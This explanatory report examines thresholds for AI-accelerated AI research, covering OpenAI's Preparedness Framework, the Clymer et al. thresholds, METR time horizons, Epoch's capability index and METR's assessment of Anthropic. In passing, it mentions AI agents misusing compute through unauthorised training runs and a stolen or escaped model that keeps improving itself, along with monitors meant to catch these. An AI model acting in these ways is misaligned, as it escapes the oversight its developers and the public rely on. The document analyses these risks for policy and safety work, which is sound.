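OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High security standard.

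OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and doing so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

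This wording dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, links to the 2025 version, and the company was still rating its models as High or Critical in November. But OpenAI no longer considers the framework sufficient, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach. By late September the company was working on a way to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It has since proposed limits based on pretraining loss.

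The fivefold threshold is hard to apply. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. But OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, announced o3 in December and released it the following April. The step from o1 to o3 took about 14 weeks to the announcement and 31 to the release, so a pace five times faster could mean a generation every three to six weeks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare releases, or specified how long "several months" is.

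The threshold comes late even on a charitable reading. If a generation takes four weeks and "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about three improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 before it had to respond. OpenAI says it is concerned that new risks could emerge faster than its oversight practices could identify and reduce them. The framework doesn't explain why that would happen at five times the 2024 pace rather than two or three times.

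OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce frameworks like this one. Outside enforcement would address the conflict of interest, but auditors would still need a definition of a generation.

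OpenAI has crossed the lower threshold, High. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) placed that model below High. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level that OpenAI treats as indicating High. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and called it the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model was High, but did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if it mattered most.

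The September rating is compatible with heavy use of agents at OpenAI. In mid-August, its research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. That figure measures effort rather than output, and Kahn reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The High threshold also refers to every researcher, and use was very uneven. The median researcher spent a little over $600 a day on agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000.

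A Critical rating for self-improvement might not lead to a long halt. The same halt clause applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. It paused some work, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on September 3. The length of any halt over self-improvement would also depend on how soon OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough.

### Google DeepMind and the "bare minimum" thresholds

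Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the February 2025 version, which describes the danger as "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". The fear is that someone will acquire or spread other powerful models unsafely. OpenAI's description focuses more on its own oversight falling behind. These risks call for different responses, since better security can keep a model away from thieves but doesn't give the developer's staff more time to understand it.

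Clymer and colleagues cover both problems. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, with backgrounds including academia, industry and policymaking. The workshop started from a 2024 statement in which international scientists called for a red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval and help. It was unclear what meaningful approval would involve, so the participants tried to specify the minimum that developers should have in place at two thresholds.

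Threshold One is the point at which AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. A developer has reached it when giving up its agents would cost more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, Clymer and colleagues recommend, developers should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and establish that they are safe, even as AI takes over the work;
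- have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other AI to catastrophic capabilities, with little compute and little human help. "Rapidly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, developers should:

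- quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally;
- have enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

Threshold Two's most distinctive part is its limit on human help, which is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. A developer whose AI tripled the pace of progress with the help of 500 expert researchers would not necessarily have crossed it. The limit on compute is much looser, at just under 100 times what frontier developers use for training. At the 4.2-fold annual growth that Anthropic used for its baseline, the industry would need more than three years to scale up that much. The threshold is therefore better suited to the danger of a stolen or escaped model that keeps improving than to the danger of a developer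 moving too fast.

The paper suggests tracking how much code AI agents write, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them for Threshold One. The same indicators apply to Threshold Two, as do the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. But Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, because it is hard to tell whether a gradual trend will continue for another year. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and none of their four recommendations is to slow down.

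Threshold One is probably the easiest of these thresholds to reach. Laying off half the staff would reduce their output by at most about half, so AI that doubled their productivity should be enough to reach the threshold. If METR's July estimate for Anthropic's researchers was roughly right, Anthropic had reached Threshold One by then, about four months before it announced that it met its own threshold.

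### One developer, different verdicts

The table shows how many doublings of effective compute a hypothetical developer gets in a year from better software and from more chips.

| Doublings per year | 2020 to 2023 | 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| From software | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| From more chips | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

If AI is responsible for the recent gain, this developer has reached Davidson's danger threshold, because its software is improving three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. It is still far from OpenAI's threshold, at which a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. Total progress is only 1.4 times as fast as in 2024, so that generation now takes 14 weeks. Total progress is also only 1.7 times as fast as in 2020 to 2023, which falls short of a doubling like the one in Anthropic's threshold.

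Most of the disagreement comes from what each threshold measures. To reach five times its total 2024 pace without buying chips any faster, the developer would need 15.5 software doublings a year, more than ten times its 2024 software pace. The baseline also matters, since the developer's software progress has only doubled when measured against 2024.

The length of the fast period can also change the answer. If the developer had spent 14 months at the 2024 pace and then only four months at the faster one, it would have made 33 months' worth of software progress in 18 months, just short of the three years in Davidson's main warning sign.

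Davidson's threefold acceleration threshold and Anthropic's original twofold threshold are closer than they look. Davidson's threshold corresponds to an eightfold gain from training algorithms in a year. Anthropic's 2025 figures include a threefold annual gain from post-training improvements, which becomes $3^3$ if those improvements also arrive three times as fast. Combined with the remaining 4.2-fold gain in Anthropic's figures, the year's total is $8 \times 3^3 \times 4.2$, or about 900-fold. This is close to the roughly 1,000-fold gain that Anthropic used for two years of progress in one.

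OpenAI's fivefold threshold is far more permissive than either of the other two. By Redwood's formula, AI would have to make the staff about 34 times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast, compared with 5.3 times as fast to double its pace.

### What a lagging trigger costs

A leading indicator, such as a model's score on research tasks, is evidence about what the model could do, while a lagging indicator, such as a year's progress in six months, is evidence of what has already happened. Lagging indicators are harder to dismiss as speculation, but waiting for them uses up time that the developer may need for its safeguards.

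How much time depends on how sharply progress accelerates. Suppose the speed starts at its normal level and doubles every six months. After $t$ months, the developer has made

$$\frac{6}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/6}-1\right)$$

months of progress at the normal speed. Ignoring the differences in baseline and in what each threshold counts, the triggers come in this order:

| Event | Month | Speed by then | Progress since the start, in normal months |
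|---|---|---|---|
| A year's progress in six months (Davidson, if AI is very likely the cause) | 8.8 | 2.8 times | 15 |
| Speed reaches Davidson's danger threshold | 9.5 | 3 times | 17 |
| Three years' progress in 18 months (Davidson, if AI is plausibly the cause) | 13.2 | 4.6 times | 31 |
| Three months at five times the normal speed or more (OpenAI) | 16.9 | 7.1 times | 53 |

Davidson's main warning sign appears almost four months after the danger threshold. It is measured over a long period to guard against flukes, but that period includes many months of slower progress, which make the final pace harder to see. The sign gives advance warning only if the pace of progress takes more than about 14 months to double. Davidson anticipated that the sign would fail in a sudden acceleration, so the proposal also includes a test of research ability.

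In this example, AI would make about 18 months of normal progress during the three months spent confirming OpenAI's fivefold speed. That wait might be acceptable if the developer then stopped for as long as necessary. But Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices take more than two years to put in place, so it would be a bad time to start preparing. Two years at seven times the normal speed would bring 14 years' worth of progress.

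Leading indicators can save that time only if they come early enough. OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical is an agent that surpasses human research scientists, but AI somewhat below that level could already speed up research a great deal. The forum post instead proposes halting when an independent body finds that a model has reached a two-month time horizon on METR's measure. Two months is about 330 working hours, roughly 20 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably with its current tasks, so someone would first have to build a much harder test.

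A test that triggers early enough will also produce false alarms. By September 2026, OpenAI believed it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Such a system could plausibly pass half of Davidson's ten tasks if they were basic, even though OpenAI still rated Astra below High. Davidson's answer is to start with an easy test and write a harder one as models get close to passing. Each new test must still be too easy for a model capable of tripling the pace to plausibly fail, which becomes harder to establish as the tasks get longer.

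## Public trend lines: task length and capability indexes

Most of the thresholds developers have set depend on their internal data. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index are public, and outsiders can repeat much of the analysis. No developer has promised to slow down in response to either measure. But both cover several years, so anyone can work out when a "twice as fast" rule would have been triggered.

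### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, all scored by software. Of these, 66 were single steps that took a programmer up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took people between a minute and about 30 hours, and the last seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

METR sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. When METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

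The model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits the S-shaped success curve to the results to find the 50% point. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that near-identical puzzles cannot dominate the result.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. On a curve with that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at 80% of 48-minute tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 12% of 40-hour tasks. These percentages mostly reflect differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

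The human times are for capable people who are new to the project. When METR tested AI on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a new hire two hours and may take an experienced colleague much less.

### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is, and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, from the AI scores themselves, because it has no times for humans. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose 88% means two units above the difficulty and 12% means two units below. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and the newest scores 50% on the hard one. The newer model is therefore two units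 above the old one, and the newest is two units above that. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

METR's curve uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans in place of difficulty, and the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. A steady rise on Epoch's index is therefore roughly comparable to the time horizon doubling at regular intervals.

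### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

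In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said growth might have sped up in 2024. In early 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon doubled about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for models from 2025 alone. The midpoint of these two estimates is about 3.5 months.

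The latest measurements are in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra that finish tasks that take people about a work week.

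If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year, which is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 10 for 3.6 months. On a logarithmic scale, the slope rose by a factor of $7/3.6$, or 1.94. In February 2025, the best horizon was about 50 minutes. At the old seven-month pace, it would have reached about five hours by the time OpenAI released Astra, but it had reached a work week.

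In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. A model can therefore raise its time horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Here this strengthens the evidence for a real acceleration, although in principle it could create a false one. Between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 7.8 months, entirely within the easy range. From there to Opus 4.5, where each doubling should have been harder, it doubled every 4.0 months. The exact pace depends a lot on the endpoint. Ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

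### Epoch's trend break of April 2024

Epoch AI found a similar change in its index. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a single date, trying 5,000 possible dates and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%.

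A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using two standard scores that penalise the extra flexibility. One score favoured the bent line by about 13 to 1 and the other by about 6 to 1. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on the first score and 80% on the second.

Progress probably did accelerate, but by an uncertain amount. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date it began. Epoch found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

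### When a "twice as fast" rule would have gone off

On the headline figures, whether task length is now growing twice as fast depends on rounding. A doubling time of 3.5 months is exactly twice as fast as seven months, while 3.6 months falls just short. Epoch AI's index also falls short, at 1.85 times. But Epoch has since found that the record score for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year, 2.3 times as fast as the 6 points a year for other models.

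A usable rule also needs a window over which to measure speed. Suppose a regulator had compared the index's record with the record a year earlier, and the alarm went off when the gain reached twice the old pace of 8.3 points a year. With Epoch's present scores, the rule would have worked like this:

| Date and new record holder | Record | Record a year earlier | Gain | Multiple of old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
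| September 2024, o1-mini | 136.6 | 126.2 | 10.5 | 1.25 |
| December 2024, o1 | 142.7 | 126.2 | 16.5 | 1.98 |
| March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 126.5 | 18.1 | 2.17 |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 150.0 | 130.0 | 20.0 | 2.40 |
| November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 136.6 | 16.4 | 1.97 |
| June 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 147.1 | 15.4 | 1.85 |

The alarm would have gone off on March 31, 2025, almost a year after the trend break. It would have stopped on September 12, when o1-mini's high score became the year-earlier score used for comparison, and gone off again for six days in December. In the first half of 2026, the ratio stayed at or below 1.9 because the 2024 jump had dropped out of the window, although progress had not slowed much.

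Even this result is generous, because the calculation uses scores that nobody had at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and with a score at the bottom of that range, the alarm would not have gone off in March. Epoch's analysis of the trend break used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the estimated date of the break.

Developers did not slow down. OpenAI set the next record 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers set five more before the end of the year. It isn't clear that they should have slowed down, because in March 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour and few of the dangers that motivate a slowdown were close. A rule based only on speed would have called for a slowdown early on but not later, as models became much more capable.

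### A one-off gain from reasoning models

The main alternative explanation is that developers found one very productive new method. Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation against seven others, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity. Epoch fitted each one to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It used four measures: its index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a machine learning test. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions on the first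 three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for a single break is not conclusive.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. Epoch AI had only a year of earlier data for it, so it could have missed a change. But uneven progress would make sense if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration seen elsewhere. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch estimated that reasoning was equivalent to four times as much extra training compute on competition mathematics as on difficult science questions.

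The dates look awkward for this explanation, because Epoch's trend break comes five months before the first reasoning model. The method may account for that. Epoch's two lines had to meet, so they could not show a sudden jump. If progress jumps by $J$ points and then continues at a faster pace, the two lines cross before the jump, by

$$\frac{J}{s_2-s_1}\ \text{years}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the old and new slopes. With Epoch's slopes, a jump of about three points in September 2024 would put the crossing in April. The actual jump was at least that large. The record went from 130.0 in June to 136.6 with o1-mini, when the old trend would have added about two points.

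Progress has not returned to its old pace since reasoning models arrived, as it should have if reasoning had given only a one-off boost. Epoch's record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These figures also show no sign of a second acceleration in public models up to June 2026, so the acceleration may be one-off in that sense.

The other possibility is a faster pace that lasts only while compute for reinforcement learning is catching up with compute for the rest of training. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and reaches 50% two years later, while total compute grows 4.2-fold a year, its compute grows about 30-fold a year. Once its share stops rising, its compute can grow only as fast as the total, which is 2.4 times slower on a logarithmic scale. Progress should then slow too, unless something else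 makes up the difference.

Some observers expected that slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures don't show it yet. Reinforcement learning may still have room to grow, or AI's contribution to research may be replacing the gains that are running out. The public trend lines would look much the same in both cases, but the implications for 2027 are very different.

### Separate speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic

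nostalgebraist bases an argument for the reinforcement-learning explanation on the gap between OpenAI's speedup in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Ten of the twelve models that set a record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and April 2026 came from OpenAI, so the industry's trend in that period was mostly OpenAI's. Many people credited Anthropic's later speedup to coding agents, which nobody had proposed as a cause of the earlier acceleration because agents were then too weak.

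But the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if agents had doubled the pace again on top of the gain from reasoning. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

Epoch's public scores fit the first part of this argument fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by 22.4 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, about 1.7 times as fast. However, the second period covers only eight months and ends with an unusually strong model.

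The timing is a problem for the second part. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length before answering. It scored 7.5 points higher than Anthropic's best model of four months earlier, so Anthropic got at least some of the boost from reasoning well before its steeper trend began. nostalgebraist can reply that large-scale training came later than the first reasoning model. Outsiders can't check that without knowing how much compute Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning during 2025, which is not public.

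Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos, but thinks the internal models METR examined rule that out.

The dispute matters more for forecasts than for the immediate case for slowing down. A late boost from a known method will probably fade, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep accelerating. But safeguards that take a fixed time to build can fall behind either way.

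### When models outrun the longest tasks

A time horizon is reliable only when the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had about 230 tasks in March, none longer than 30 hours. If a model passed 80% of the 30-hour tasks, METR would know only that its 50% horizon was longer than 30 hours. Any estimate would depend on how steeply the success rate is assumed to fall on longer tasks. The typical slope used above would give a horizon of 150 hours, while a somewhat steeper curve would give 95 hours and a somewhat shallower one 300.

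Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. In January, Cotra had expected the best model's time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, there was little doubt that this forecast was too low, even with such a wide interval.

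Small choices also had large effects. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. In another check, METR scored the model as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its horizon to 9 hours, even though it was credited with more successes, because without careless failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply at the long end.

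The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their official lengths.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in human task times than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the points on a logarithmic chart move up by the same distance and the slope stays the same.

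A rate threshold is therefore more reliable here than a level threshold, since a trigger at a 40-hour horizon could be wrong by a factor of two. But a 10% error in the doubling time is still too large for a rule that triggers at exactly twice the old speed. If the estimate is 3.6 months and the true doubling time is between 3.2 and 4.0, the speedup is between 1.8 and 2.2.

METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would bias the slope. Their times on those tasks would be too short, making recent models look less capable than they are and hiding some of the acceleration. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

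### Work that needs judgement

METR's new tasks let it measure longer time horizons, but tasks that a computer can score get harder to find as their length increases. Part of the November update therefore tests judgement, and the models did worse on that part. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

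These results matter for thresholds on AI research because choosing what to investigate is one of the hardest parts of research to check. However, they measure only the current level of ability, so models could be far behind people at designing evaluations and still be improving quickly. METR would need several rounds of the same test to find out. AI may also be able to speed up research overall by accelerating only the checkable parts while people supply the judgement.

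Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. For September 2026, Naam converts Epoch's index into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks imply about 12 minutes, and Google's data imply about 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, and some requests in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone to complete.

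A constant gap, even a hundredfold one, would not change the doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months is a short record, but if the difference persists, progress could cross a rate threshold based on benchmarks without crossing one based on the work that AI actually does in a laboratory.

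## METR's measurement of acceleration inside Anthropic

Public trend lines leave out the models that developers use internally but haven't released, and they can't show why progress sped up. METR tried to fill both gaps at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

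### Eleven weeks of access

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, forecasts for a future model, and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how good they were.

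METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This gap is significant because slowing AI by capping the share of compute that goes to capability research would require this audit.

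### Two years of benchmark progress in one

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. For models that Anthropic never released, METR had the date when most employees could start using them, so it could place them on the same timeline as public models.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
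|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how to analyse the scores, which is at least as important. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether progress sped up slightly or its pace nearly tripled.

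METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers' models distorts the comparison. The first explanation would make 1.4 the better estimate, while the second would favour 1.9.

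METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence the public cannot see, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. The judgement applies only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thinks its estimate might be too high, partly because "messy" work may not have sped up as much.

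Anthropic's own system cards had recently put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and at about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz, and adding the latest internal models raised the figure to 1.9.

### A steeper trend or one big jump?

A straight line fitted to a short period can mistake a single jump for a faster pace. Anthropic's trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and the company put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Suppose the old pace never changed, but halfway through a year one new model raised every later score by 5.8 points. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would have a slope of

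$$13.6 + 1.5 \times 5.8 \approx 22.3$$

points a year, or 1.6 times the true pace. The factor of 1.5 arises because the fitted line tilts to pass through both the low scores before the jump and the high ones after it.

A larger model could plausibly explain such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus models, and suggests that Anthropic put an unusual amount of compute into it. If so, later models might return to a slower pace, though perhaps one still above the old trend.

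METR's best evidence against this explanation comes from unreleased models, which kept improving faster than the old trend after Mythos Preview. That makes a jump with no lasting acceleration unlikely, but doesn't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's AECI chart with different trend lines. In one version, which excluded Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, scores jumped with Mythos and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier slope. In another, the slope rose to 1.69 times the earlier one when dprkay moved the change to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers need to make good use of a new model.

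A jump adds another adjustable parameter to the fit, and few models come after it, so a good match is not strong evidence for dprkay's version. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. When dprkay excluded the Mythos models, the remaining trend rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were partly catching up by learning from Mythos outputs.

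METR had not replied in the thread by November 11. The disagreement is fairly small, since dprkay also thinks progress is now about twice as fast. But dprkay hypothesizes that the doubling is recent and that the pace for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times. If so, the acceleration is still increasing, which would be more worrying than a pace that doubled in October 2025 and then held steady.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

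METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, was due to AI. It considered what else might have changed, because nobody can run Anthropic for a year without its AI tools to measure this share directly.

Training compute was the easiest alternative explanation to test. Its normal growth was already part of the baseline, so only faster growth could explain a steeper trend, and METR was confident that growth had not sped up. McCandlish later said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which also suggests that it had not. One model, such as Mythos Preview, could still have received more than the usual share of compute, which is why dprkay still finds a jump plausible.

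Staffing is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and dprkay counted one more, of the 11 researchers quoted, who ranked it in the top two. As with compute, the baseline already included ordinary hiring, and extra hiring would have had to be enormous to explain a doubling by itself. By Redwood Research's formula, making every researcher twice as fast speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3 times, and doubling the number of researchers should help less than that because they have to coordinate. A few exceptional hires could still matter more than you would expect from their number.

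Some of the evidence for AI's role is straightforward. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that people now test many more ideas with AI. Employees also answered informal Slack polls by choosing an emoji. Their average answer for October was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work roughly 12-fold.

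METR gave the polls very little weight, which seems right. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because earlier research showed that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Taken literally, a 12-fold speedup would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast by Redwood's formula, well above METR's central estimate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the polls may not be far off. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

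1. To double overall progress without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
2. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

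This shows that a tenfold gain in labour is compatible with progress only doubling. It is weak evidence that the gain is tenfold, because the estimate depends on how much experiments limit research and how quickly ideas run out, and neither is known precisely.

METR judged that much of the initial speedup in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, and that AI became the main cause only later. So nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic was getting a late boost from reinforcement learning could be partly right. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on the cause. One of them favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

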